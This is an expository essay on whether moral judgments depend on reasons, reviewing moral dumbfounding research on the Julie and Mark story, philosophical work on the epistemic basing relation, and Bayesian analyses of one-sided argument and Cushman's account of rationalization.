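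| What would count against the account? | Distracting people while they judge often changes their verdicts as well as their reasons | People with nothing to defend reject strong arguments as readily as weak ones | People report embarrassing causes of their behavior as accurately as flattering ones |

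## Do moral judgments depend on the reasons people give for them?

If people reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterward, as Haidt claims, they should keep most of their verdicts even when their reasons are refuted. Haidt tested this with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, the honors student who ran the experiment. An interviewer argued with people about stories written to make their moral judgments hard to defend. No journal published the study, but Lund University issued it as a report, *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). Psychologists have disagreed ever since about how to interpret the interviews.

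### Julie and Mark

In the best-known story, Julie and Mark are brother and sister, both college students, on vacation together in France. One night, alone in a beach cabin, they agree to have sex because they think they might enjoy it. Julie is taking birth control pills, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The interviewer then asks whether what they did was OK.

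These details rule out the reasons that Western participants usually give. When a participant condemned the siblings, the interviewer played devil's advocate. If she mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, he could point to the two forms of birth control. If she said that Julie and Mark would get hurt, he could answer that no harm had come to them, and if she called the act disgusting, he replied that this didn't make it wrong. Many participants dropped one reason after another and finally said they couldn't explain why the act was wrong but knew that it was.

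The participants also discussed a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a body donated to the pathology lab where she works. For comparison, they discussed Kohlberg's story about Heinz, because people can usually defend their views on it. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of online lecture notes, the participants made the fewest unsupported declarations (such as "It's just wrong!") about Heinz and significantly more about the siblings.

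The sample was small, at 31 undergraduates from the University of Virginia. Twenty percent of them said at the start that the siblings' behavior was OK, and 32 percent did at the end, an increase of about four people. Haidt told the philosopher Tamler Sommers (2005) that some of the others seemed flustered by their lack of reasons. Some were what Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded", and said with complete poise that they couldn't explain their judgment.

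### From stubbornness to a claim about causes

Haidt concluded that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes. The argument from the interviews to that conclusion has several steps:

1. If participants had condemned the siblings because of certain reasons, they would have stopped once they saw that those reasons failed.
2. The interviewer got them to see that the reasons they gave had failed.
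3. They had no other reasons.
4. Most of them went on condemning the siblings.
5. So reasons did not cause the condemnation. Something else did, presumably a flash of revulsion.

The interviewers observed only that participants went on condemning the siblings. The rest is assumption or inference, and people who judge on the basis of reasons may not change their minds as soon as they lose an argument. Suppose a juror votes to convict after hearing six weeks of evidence. A year later, a friend rebuts the only two pieces of evidence she still remembers. She may sensibly go on thinking that the defendant was guilty, because she knows that she once had more evidence. Her verdict was based on reasons, even though refuting the ones she can still state doesn't change it.

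The claim that revulsion caused a participant's verdict needs separate support, because showing that her stated reasons didn't cause it doesn't show what did. The experiments with foul smells and bitter drinks give little reason to think that disgust has much effect on moral judgments.

### What the participants believed

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, questioned whether participants had accepted the rebuttals. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable they found parts of the story. The students readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that neither they nor those close to them would suffer bad consequences (20). If Haidt's participants had the same doubts, many of them were condemning something they expected to do harm.

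The interviewer's arguments might still have removed such doubts, so Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. These students could choose reasons from a list of possible harms and add their own. The experimenter then went through the siblings' precautions and told the students it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the students who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from 2.0 to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

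When the experimenter asked whether they could believe that there would be no bad consequences, all 21 said no, although the results up to then had looked like a successful replication. Seventeen had dropped their reasons about harm while still expecting harm, and when the experimenter pointed this out, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have. Six couldn't explain why they had dropped them. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

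The students even withdrew reasons that the rebuttal did not address. Seventeen of them had mentioned a rule against incest or the risk of harm, rather than actual harm, and 15 of these gave up at least one such reason. They did not need to, just as someone who condemns drunk driving need not change her mind because the driver got home safely. The interview changed what people were willing to say much more than what they believed.

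Royzman and colleagues also thought Haidt's team had not counted some good reasons. "It's immoral" may be short for a rule that the siblings broke, and all six students who began with a remark of this kind could state such a rule when asked. In another of the original tasks, participants refused to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it. Haidt's team counted them as dumbfounded if they still refused after hearing that there was no risk of disease. But drinking it would be unpleasant, and that is a reason to refuse, just as pain is a reason to refuse a harmless electric shock.

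### Three of fourteen

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason to condemn the siblings. They gave 53 students the story and asked for a verdict. Four weeks later, they asked the same students whether breaking a moral norm for fun is always wrong or wrong only if it harms someone, and whether they could believe that the siblings' behavior would do no harm. Only 14 students believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless violations are acceptable, which left them no available reason to condemn the siblings. Four of the 14 had condemned them when first asked.

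The researchers interviewed all four and pointed out the conflict. One man explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, so three of the 14 had really disapproved. Of those three, one woman withdrew her condemnation, another gave up the principle that only harm makes an act wrong, and the remaining man kept his verdict but admitted that it contradicted his other answers.

Royzman and colleagues report this as one dumbfounded person in 53, or 1.9 percent, which is not significantly different from zero. That percentage is correct but easy to misread, because most of the 53 either approved of the act or had a reason to condemn it, so they could not have counted as dumbfounded. Only three people could have, and one of them did, but three people are too few to support a conclusion. The interviews also put the students under pressure to be consistent. Before the interviews, the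 count was four in 53, which is significantly above zero. According to the lecture notes, Royzman and colleagues also never tested the original prediction, that harmless offenses produce more dumbfounding than dilemmas like Heinz's.

A more informative comparison in the same data is between students who accepted at least one reason and those who accepted none. About 36 of the 53 students disapproved, including four of the 14 who accepted none (29 percent). By subtraction, about 32 of the 39 who accepted at least one disapproved (82 percent). Doubts about the siblings' future relationship also predicted disapproval better than reported nausea did, and nausea no longer predicted it significantly once the researchers controlled for those doubts.

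We would expect this if the verdicts depended on reasons. But thinking that an act is wrong may also lead someone to expect harm from it. Royzman and colleagues cite experiments by Kurt Gray and others suggesting that this happens quickly and automatically, but they reply that a sincere expectation of harm is a reason to disapprove whatever its origin. That is a good answer to the charge that participants had no reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons produced the disapproval.

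Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, came closer to showing this by drawing some participants' attention to harm that could have happened but didn't. Those participants judged the taboo violations more severely, and the researchers concluded that many people are sensitive to at least one reason, the likelihood of harm. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled what people were thinking about. But it shows only that thinking about risk can make a verdict harsher. People may have reached the verdict itself before they thought about risk.

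### Endorsing a reason and relying on it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) that Royzman and colleagues had excluded too many people, because people can endorse a reason that didn't influence their judgment. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much trouble. His friend John agrees, and adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded anyway. Pat says "Yeah, exactly!", though the crowd played no part in his decision. Similarly, a student who agrees, when a survey suggests it, that the siblings might suffer may not have condemned them for that reason.

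McHugh and colleagues therefore asked participants to write down their reasons before they saw any suggestions about harm. After reading counterarguments, participants chose among three answers: that the siblings' behavior wasn't wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only participants who chose the last answer as dumbfounded. They then compared rules for excluding people who might have had a reason after all.

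In their second and third studies, they also asked about boxing, contact sports, and other activities that might harm the people who take part. They reasoned that a participant who condemned the siblings because of possible harm should condemn these activities too.

| Participants who couldn't think of a reason | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
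| Excluding those who endorsed a reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Excluding only those who also wrote it down unprompted | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| Excluding people for harm-based reasons only if they also applied them to sports | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

The results support McHugh and colleagues' complaint about endorsement. In the largest study, 125 people said there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did, and 66 of them had endorsed a principle or a belief about harm that was supposed to explain why people condemn it. Those 66 were not basing their judgments on the principle or belief they had endorsed. The same study also found nine cases of dumbfounding among 84 people under the strict rule that Royzman and colleagues had used.

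The replacement tests also have problems. In the second study, only one of 111 participants wrote down a concern about harm, endorsed it and applied it to sports too. But boxers agree to known risks under rules, and plenty of people who enjoy rugby would think it foolish to risk a lifelong relationship for one night. The test refutes the principle that any activity that might cause harm is wrong, which few people believe. McHugh and colleagues accept that people may use narrower principles about particular kinds of harm. Requiring people to write down their reasons also assumes that they can report what influenced them, which Nisbett and Wilson's work gives us reason to doubt.

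Dumbfounding still occurred online, without an interviewer and much of the social pressure, so that pressure can't be the whole explanation. The online format may have encouraged it in another way, because clicking "I can't think of a reason" is easier than typing one. Even so, the online rates are far below the 68 percent who stuck to their judgment in the original interviews. An earlier paper, *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), reported 20 and 16 percent for two computer-based samples, or 32 and 24 percent with unsupported declarations included. Most people who condemned the siblings gave a reason, and McHugh and colleagues concluded in 2020 that dumbfounding seems to be real but less common than the early reports suggested.

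Some participants may also have looked for something wrong with the act when what troubled them was the person. Uhlmann and Zhu use this distinction between judging an act and judging a person to approach dumbfounding. Someone who hears about a man having sex with a chicken carcass may be alarmed by what this suggests about him. If an interviewer then asks her what is wrong with the act, she may have no answer, although she could have said a good deal about the man.

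### Distracted judges

Haidt and Björklund wrote in 2008 that a second study had confirmed Haidt's prediction about distraction. Half the participants did an attention task at the same time, which made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. The 2000 manuscript doesn't include this study. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), by McHugh and colleagues, reports a much larger test with 1,686 participants. The researchers recorded their predictions beforehand. Distracted participants gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but their judgments did not change. As the lecture notes point out, however, the study found no clear evidence either way for the story of Julie and Mark alone, perhaps because too few people had read it.

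Research on other dilemmas has produced similar results. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined experiments on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. In these experiments, researchers distracted people, tired them out, hurried them, or encouraged them to rely on intuition or on reflection. On average, these methods made no significant difference to the verdicts, even in the emotionally difficult cases where many psychologists most expected one. The average could be close to zero because effects in opposite directions cancelled out, but it doesn't support the idea that people work out their answers to these dilemmas on the spot.

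That result matches Haidt's prediction, but its support is limited because distraction interferes with reasoning that people are doing at the time. The juror who had already weighed six weeks of evidence could still say "guilty" while counting backward from a hundred, and she would probably do worse at explaining why.

It is also less clear than it once was which cases leave people without reasons. In 2023 McHugh and another group of researchers found dumbfounding among 165 Chinese participants, 181 Indian participants and 264 people mainly from North Africa and the Middle East. The story about the siblings most reliably dumbfounds Western participants. In the Chinese sample the highest rate came from the story about cannibalism, and in the other two it came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. Someone is certain to die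 in that case, so a lack of harm cannot explain why people were short of reasons.

Haidt recalls that in his interviews with Hersh about sexual morality, conservatives were more likely than liberals to become dumbfounded. The differences were largest on homosexuality, which was then fiercely disputed in politics, and much smaller on consensual incest.

### Arguments that changed the verdict

An interviewer who rebuts every reply gives people little chance to think. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave participants either a strong or a weak argument in defense of Julie and Mark. The strong argument was that people feel disgust at incest because inbreeding produced unhealthy children in our evolutionary past, so this disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. The weak argument was that the siblings had brought more love into the world. Some participants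 had to answer at once, while others had to wait two minutes, which gave them time to consider the argument.

Participants who had waited were more accepting of the siblings' behavior after the strong argument than after the weak one. Among those who answered immediately, the quality of the argument made no clear difference. Haidt's model can account for this, since it holds that an argument may change someone's mind by triggering a new intuition. But if arguments worked only in that way, it would be odd for a strong one to need two minutes of thought before it persuaded people more than a weak one. The result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it comes from a single experiment and depends on how much the effect of argument quality differed between the two groups, which takes a large sample to measure well.

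Paxton and colleagues also found that solving trick problems like the bat-and-ball problem made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. This finding deserves less confidence because attempts to encourage reflection made no significant difference on average in Rehren's analysis.

Reflection may affect moral judgments in ways that a simple count of "yes" and "no" answers misses. Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski ran three experiments in which they asked some participants to think about reasons for their choices. They used several versions of each dilemma, varying whether a moral norm forbade an action or called for it and, separately, what the consequences were. Thinking about reasons made participants more sensitive to norms, meaning that their answers depended more on whether the norm forbade the action or called for it.

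That is hard to reconcile with the idea, popular among trolley-problem researchers, that reflection mainly makes people count lives. One possible explanation is that norms are easy to put into words. Mercier and Sperber found that people who expect to justify a choice shift toward the option that is easiest to defend, and "It's wrong to kill" is easier to defend than a calculation. If so, the reasons changed the verdicts without necessarily improving them.

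People also reason from a judgment about a particular case to a principle. In another experiment, participants who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle (roughly, that the right act is the one with the best overall results) read about a case in which their judgment conflicted with it. They became less confident in the principle, and the change lasted several hours. If they had only been defending their existing opinions, they could have looked for an excuse to keep both the principle and the judgment.

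### Principles that people follow but cannot state

Researchers need to know what guides people's moral judgments before they can test whether people can identify it themselves. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) did this with pairs of stories that differed in a single feature. They tested three principles: that harm someone causes by acting is worse than harm she allows, that harm is worse if it involves physical contact with the victim, and that harm used as a means to a goal is worse than harm that is only a foreseen side effect.

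To illustrate the last of these, suppose you can save five people by turning a trolley onto a side track where one man is standing. In one version, a heavy object behind the man will stop the trolley, so his death is a side effect. In another, his body stops it, so you are using him as a means.

Participants' judgments followed all three principles. When they had to explain why they had judged two matching stories differently, they could generally cite physical contact or the difference between acting and allowing. They generally could not cite the difference between a means and a side effect, although it had affected their judgments in the same way.

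This finding is a problem for both sides of the dispute about Julie and Mark. People may follow a principle that many philosophers would defend without being able to state it, so being dumbfounded doesn't prove that a judgment is arbitrary. McHugh and colleagues' requirement that people write down their reasons would have missed those who followed the principle about means and side effects but couldn't state it. And people who do state the right principle may have noticed it only when they compared the stories, just as Nisbett and Bellows's observers gave correct explanations without having made the judgments. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) describe people's inability to explain strongly held moral convictions as a central motivation for theories based on intuition. The 2006 results suggest that how well people can explain their judgments depends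 on the principle involved.

### Intuitions that come from earlier reasoning

Several philosophers and psychologists accept that moral judgments are usually quick and automatic but deny that this makes them independent of reasons. In 2006 the psychologist Cordelia Fine pointed to research on prejudice, in which people who had committed themselves to treating others equally showed weaker automatic stereotyping. This was because their earlier commitment had changed the reaction, not because they deliberately suppressed it each time.

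The philosopher Hanno Sauer calls such reactions "educated intuitions". In his view, people rarely reach a moral judgment through conscious reasoning at the moment of judging. They use it beforehand to form, correct and maintain the habits that later produce judgments without effort. A woman who gives up meat after months of reading about factory farms may later recoil from a steak before she has thought about it. If a friend asks why, she will give her reasons after the judgment, but they may be the same reasons that led her to develop that reaction.

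The philosopher Peter Railton gives explicit argument a smaller role. He thinks feelings are part of a system that learns about risks and benefits from experience, much as an experienced driver slows down before she can say what looked wrong. He compares Julie and Mark to a brother and sister who play Russian roulette for fun and come to no harm. Most people would still say that playing was wrong. People who condemn Julie and Mark may likewise be responding to how badly things could have gone, even if they have never reasoned about incest and can't put the risk into words.

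Haidt agrees with part of this. According to Lacewing, he and the psychologist Darcia Narvaez both think of virtue as a kind of moral expertise that people develop over time, though Haidt puts more emphasis on what is innate and Narvaez on how people develop. The remaining dispute is whether moral reactions are trained partly through reasons, or whether children mostly absorb the reactions of the people around them and learn the matching reasons separately.

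There is little evidence on this. In 1997 Paul Rozin and colleagues reported that people who avoided meat for moral reasons found it more disgusting than people who avoided it for their health. Sauer would expect this, but people who already found meat disgusting may have been more receptive to the moral arguments. The interviews about Julie and Mark are also inconclusive, because a person whose reasons have turned into habit and a person who never had any could both say "I just know it's wrong."

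A better experiment would create a new intuition and control where it came from. Suppose participants learn about an invented island where people gather red shellfish. One group hears an argument that this is wrong because it releases a poison into the drinking water. Another group hears just as often, without any argument, that the islanders find it shameful. Both groups practice judging cases until they condemn gathering red shellfish quickly and with equal force. Weeks later, they judge new cases within a second or two while doing a distracting task. In some cases, someone gathers red shellfish without releasing the poison, and in others, someone releases the poison by gathering blue shellfish.

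If reasoning has shaped the first group's intuitions, their fast judgments should depend on whether the shellfish are poisonous, not on their color. If they have only acquired a bad feeling about red shellfish, as Haidt's account would suggest, both groups should condemn the red ones but not the blue ones. The researchers could then announce that the claim about the poison was wrong and test everyone again a week later, to see whether the fast condemnation fades in the group that had learned the argument.

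The two tests might well give different results. Royzman and colleagues mention a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, in which participants read made-up cases suggesting that risk-taking made people better or worse firefighters. The cases led participants to believe in the connection, and they went on judging almost as if it were real after the experimenters had completely discredited the cases. Similarly, a person's moral intuitions about new cases could still match what an old reason implies long after the person has learned that the reason was false.

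## Can reasons found afterwards justify a conclusion?

When people learn that someone settled on a conclusion first and found the reasons later, they usually trust the conclusion less. The argument behind this suspicion is short:

1. The reasons that a person found afterward did not produce her belief.
2. Only the reasons on which a belief rests can justify it.
3. So the reasons that she found afterward do not justify her belief.

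This follows from the two premises only if we also assume that a belief can rest only on what produced it. Philosophers have questioned that assumption, and some have also questioned whether a reason can justify a belief only if the belief rests on it.

Even a sound version of the argument would not show that the belief is unjustified. A man who spots his sister in a crowded station may say afterward that he knew her by her walk. If he is only guessing how he recognized her, her walk does not justify his belief. His belief is still justified, because he saw her and people recognize their relatives very reliably. The argument matters most when the original cause was bad, such as a wish or a superstition, and only the later reasons are good.

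### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Suppose Nadia has read a forecast of rain for tomorrow. She expects rain, but only because tomorrow is her birthday and she thinks it always rains on her birthday. The forecast gives her a good reason for her belief, but she doesn't hold the belief for that reason. Her neighbor Omar read the same forecast and expects rain because of it. Both will probably be right. But if the forecast had been for sun, Omar would have expected sun, and Nadia would still have expected rain.

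In philosophy, the basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, though this may not be enough. Nadia's case shows why the belief must be based on the reason. The forecast supports her belief but doesn't influence it, so she is right by luck.

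The usual explanation of the difference is that the forecast caused Omar's belief but not Nadia's. But a belief isn't based on everything that helps to cause it. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for thinking so. Ru Ye proposes that a reason must cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief, and he doesn't take seeing Sylvia as evidence that his leg hurts. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes. That also excludes seeing Sylvia, but it oddly implies that the conclusion of a long argument is based on the last step and not on the premises at the start.

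If a belief's causes determine its basis, people can be wrong about the basis of their own beliefs. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a demon that leaves a person's beliefs true and her reasons adequate, but makes her hold the beliefs for other, bad reasons. She may not notice. The case of the shoppers who praised one of several identical pairs of stockings suggests that people can also make this mistake in ordinary life.

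### The lawyer who trusted the cards

In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a lawyer whose client is suspected of eight gruesome murders. All the evidence suggests that the client committed the first seven, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and reading them convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. He then rechecks the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves it. He sees that the proof works, but like everyone else, he badly wants to believe that one person killed all eight victims. If he had only the proof, this wish would stop him from accepting that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, and only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome it.

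Lehrer thought that the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge. If he was right, either a belief can rest on a reason that doesn't cause it, or a reason can justify a belief that doesn't rest on it. As Bondy and Carter note in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, the case has divided philosophers ever since. Alvin Goldman found it unconvincing. When he clearly imagined a lawyer who believed solely because of the cards, it seemed wrong to him to call the lawyer's belief knowledge, or even justified.

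Marshall Swain tried to keep both Lehrer's verdict and the idea that reasons must be causes. He considered a case without the cards in which the lawyer still believes in his client's innocence and still understands the proof. In that case, the lawyer's wish to think the client guilty could not be so strong, and the proof would cause his belief. Swain held that this is enough for the lawyer's actual belief to rest on the proof.

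Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's theory with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates how long each swing takes. Her belief about the swing rests on her belief about the length. But if she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, her belief about the swing could have led her to her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to imply that each belief rests on the other.

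On Tolliver's own theory, a belief rests on a reason, roughly, if the person thinks the reason is good evidence for it, as the lawyer does about his proof. The theory has trouble with young children, who seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea of evidence. It also has trouble with a cult member who accepts his leader's word that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Accepting this does not make his belief that Paris is in France rest on his belief in God. The difficulty for post hoc reasoning is that people who rationalize sincerely nearly always think their reasons are good. If that were enough, almost every rationalization would become the true basis of the belief it defends.

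Keith Korcz combined the two approaches. He allows a belief to rest on a reason either because the reason causes the belief or because the person judges the reason to be a good one, provided that this judgment comes from considering the reason and the belief themselves. That excludes the cult member, who is only repeating what his leader told him. Critics complain that Korcz has joined two unrelated conditions, but he has a serious motive for doing so, since it would be strange if carefully examining and accepting a piece of evidence could never affect what a belief rests on.

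Other accounts lead to different verdicts on the lawyer. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes one in which, roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. The lawyer would fail this test, because he would keep trusting the cards even if someone found a mistake in his proof. Another account relies on what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. The experiments with swapped photographs make this account hard to accept, because people in them defended a choice by citing features of a face they had rejected.

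Much of the disagreement goes away if we consider the proof and the lawyer separately. If he presents the proof in court and the jurors follow it, they will have an excellent reason to acquit on the eighth charge, however he came to look for it. But they should not treat his confidence as further evidence, because he would have been just as confident without the proof, and would have believed in guilt if the cards had indicated guilt.

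### When a later reason takes over

A reason can sustain a belief without having caused it. The philosopher Paul Moser's theory requires a reason to sustain a belief, regardless of how the belief began. Ye's theory also seems to allow someone to acquire a belief for one reason and later hold it for another.

Suppose Lehrer's lawyer loses his faith in the cards a year after the trial, and by then no longer cares whether one person committed all the murders. If he still believes his client is innocent, and would stop believing it if someone refuted the proof, his belief now rests on the proof. The proof can justify the belief even though it did not produce it, so the skeptical argument fails.

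A belief can also rest on two things at once. For example, a woman who trusts a surgeon because he is her cousin may later read that his patients do unusually well. If either fact alone would be enough to keep her trust, her belief has a good basis as well as a bad one. To find out, we would have to ask whether she would still trust him if he were not her cousin, or if she had not read about his patients, because the order in which she learned the two facts doesn't tell us.

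People often need later reasons because they have forgotten the original ones. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but can't remember how they learned it. Some philosophers think that the forgotten source still justifies the belief. Others point out that a person can now support the belief by noting that she feels sure of it and that this feeling has usually been reliable about such things. She found this reason long after she formed the belief, but it is still a legitimate reason.

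A later reason can justify a belief if it comes to sustain that belief. People are not good judges of whether this has happened. The students who gave up their reasons for condemning Julie and Mark but kept their verdict had presumably thought those reasons mattered. Even a reason that does sustain a belief may support it less than it seems to, because of how the person found it.

### What the clever arguer's list is worth

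In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, tells a parable about two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs on the boxes are uncertain evidence of which one. An honest inquirer would list all the signs, weigh them, and write the answer at the bottom of the page. A "clever arguer" hired to promote box B first writes at the bottom that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favor box B, such as a blue stamp, and leaves out any that favor box A.

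Yudkowsky argues that the value of the written conclusion depends on how well it was connected with the contents of the boxes when the arguer wrote it. Nothing the arguer later adds above it can improve that connection. In an online discussion called *Against the Bottom Line*, a contributor applies the idea to a driver deciding whether to fix her brakes. Clever arguments made after she decides will not affect what happens on the road. The outcome depends on how well she decided, whether by following the car's manual or consulting a Ouija board. Yudkowsky meant the parable mainly as a warning to people about their own thinking, and less as a way to criticize others.

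He is right that if an arguer promotes whichever box he is paid to promote, the conclusion at the bottom of his page is no evidence of which box holds the diamond. But the blue stamp is real evidence, and a reader who hadn't noticed it learns something when the arguer points it out. How much she learns depends on how he chose what to show her.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and five independent considerations bear on it. Each has an 80 percent chance of favoring the claim if the claim is true, and a 20 percent chance if the claim is false. A reader picks one consideration at random and finds that it favors the claim. This result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Since the reader began with even odds, the odds that the claim is true are now 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80.

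Now suppose that an advocate examines all five and shows her one that favors the claim. Its weight as evidence depends on how likely he was to find one. If the claim is true, he will fail only if all five go against it, so his chance of success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent. If the claim is false, his chance is still 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The ratio of these chances is only about 1.49, so the probability that the claim is true rises to only about 60 percent. A reader who treats the advocate's choice as a random one will put it at 80 percent.

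| What the reader learns | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consideration, picked at random, favors the claim | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| An advocate searched all five and shows one in favor | 0.9997 | 0.6723 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| Three of the five favor the claim and two do not | 0.2048 | 0.0512 | 4 | 0.80 |
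| An advocate shows one in favor and an opponent shows one against | 0.672 | 0.672 | 1 | 0.50 |
| An opponent searched all five and found none against | 0.3277 | 0.0003 | 1,024 | 0.999 |

The more material the advocate can search, the weaker his example is as evidence. With 20 considerations instead of five, the ratio falls to 1.01, because he could almost always find an example. The reader often doesn't know how many considerations he examined.

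When the reader sees all five considerations, including any an advocate would have left out, and three favor the claim, the ratio is 4 again. It no longer matters who collected them or why. An opponent helps only if the exchange goes on long enough. If each side presents one item and stops, the reader is back at 0.50, since both could probably have found something whatever the truth. But if a determined opponent examines all five and finds nothing against the claim, all five must favor it. An advocate's reasons therefore deserve much more trust when other people have had the chance and the motive to attack them, which is why group argument can correct a one-sided search.

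The same arithmetic applies to someone who tests her own hunch. If she keeps it whenever at least one of the five considerations supports it, she will keep 67 percent of her false hunches, so having found a reason means little. If she keeps it only when at least three support it, she will keep 94 percent of her true hunches and only 6 percent of her false ones. If half her hunches are true to begin with, 94 percent of those she keeps under this stricter rule will be true. She starts with the conclusion in both cases, but only the stricter rule gives the evidence much chance to change it. The debaters who persuaded themselves of the side they had drawn were closer to the first case.

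These figures apply only if the considerations are independent. Five newspaper articles that repeat one press release count for little more than one article. Each consideration must also be inconclusive. If a sign never appeared on an empty box, a single example would settle the matter, however long the arguer had searched for it. The lawyer's proof is conclusive in this way, and so is the double counting the journal editor found in a manuscript she already disliked. Even so, someone who searches through many complicated proofs for one that suits him is more likely to miss a mistake in the one he picks, so a biased search is still a good reason to check the steps.

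### Learning from what one has already done

A conclusion that comes before the reasons may still be well informed if the process that produced it responded to the facts. The psychologist Fiery Cushman builds on this possibility in *Rationalization is rational* (2020). He defines rationalization as inventing, after acting, the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. People often then adopt those beliefs and desires. Cushman wanted to explain why this tendency would have evolved, since it seems to turn mistakes into convictions.

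His answer is that much human behavior comes from instincts, habits and social norms. These actions are often useful even though people do not choose them by working out what would best satisfy their desires. Natural selection has shaped people's instincts, rewards have shaped their habits, and customs that served a community badly have tended to disappear. Such an action can therefore contain information that the person has never put into words.

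Take a woman who knows nothing about snakes and jumps back from one by instinct. She asks herself why, as though she had acted on a belief. Cushman describes the ideal form of her inference with Bayes' rule, which combines how well each explanation would account for the action with how plausible it was beforehand:

P(beliefs and desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

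Suppose she takes for granted that she wants to avoid injury. Before she jumped, she would have said there was a 20 percent chance that snakes are dangerous and an 80 percent chance that they are harmless. She thinks that someone who believed a snake was dangerous would jump back 90 percent of the time, and someone who believed it was harmless only 10 percent of the time. Multiplying each prior chance by the corresponding chance of jumping gives 0.18 for dangerous and 0.08 for harmless, so the probability that snakes are dangerous rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69 percent. The idea that snakes shoot crossbows would explain the jump equally well, but it was so implausible beforehand that it remains implausible.

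Her explanation of the jump is false, because no belief about snakes caused it. Cushman calls it a "useful fiction" because the belief it gives her is true often enough to be worth having. The belief also lets her do things that instinct alone would not, such as warning a friend or moving her tent away from tall grass. Cushman doesn't claim that people do this calculation in their heads. Simpler mental processes may produce roughly the same results.

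The inference works only because people are more likely to recoil from dangerous things than from harmless ones. A man with a phobia of moths could follow the same steps and conclude that moths are dangerous. Cushman expects people to learn nothing from an action they can easily dismiss as a mistake, such as jumping away from a rubber snake, but the man with the phobia may not recognize his mistake. The new belief's reliability depends on how closely the original reaction followed the facts. Yudkowsky made the same point about the line at the bottom of the page.

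Cushman's example of a norm is a Fijian custom that forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden kinds are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants. A woman who avoids them only because others do may conclude that they are dangerous, and then decide not to feed them to her baby or to someone who is ill.

### Is rationalization common, and does it help?

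In a reply published with Cushman's article, Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer objected that most of the women in the Fijian example had reasons for obeying the rule, since they said in interviews that the foods could harm their babies. But the interviews don't settle the matter, because a woman could have inferred the danger from the custom, as Cushman proposes, or heard about it from her mother.

Dahl and Waltzer also argued that rationalization is rare and mostly affects choices between nearly equal options. Stafford made a similar complaint in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. One of Cushman's main examples was a 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues, in which people believed they had unconsciously chosen one vacation destination over another, although the experimenters had assigned the destinations at random. People then liked the "chosen" destination more,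 but by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale.

Cushman accepted that effects in such experiments are usually small, but said that his theory predicts this. A person who makes a strange, supposedly unconscious choice between nonsense words should not learn much about Greece from it. Someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece and can't say why has more to learn from that feeling. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the standard experiments provide little evidence for or against the theory, because they create actions that carry no information and Cushman's claim is about actions that carry some.

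Better evidence for part of the claim comes from people who solve the bat-and-ball problem correctly at first glance. Wim De Neys reported that they often can't explain the answer until they have thought about it longer. They reach the right answer by intuition and find a sound reason afterward. But De Neys thinks they may look for the reason to convince others, and the results don't show that finding it improves their later reasoning.

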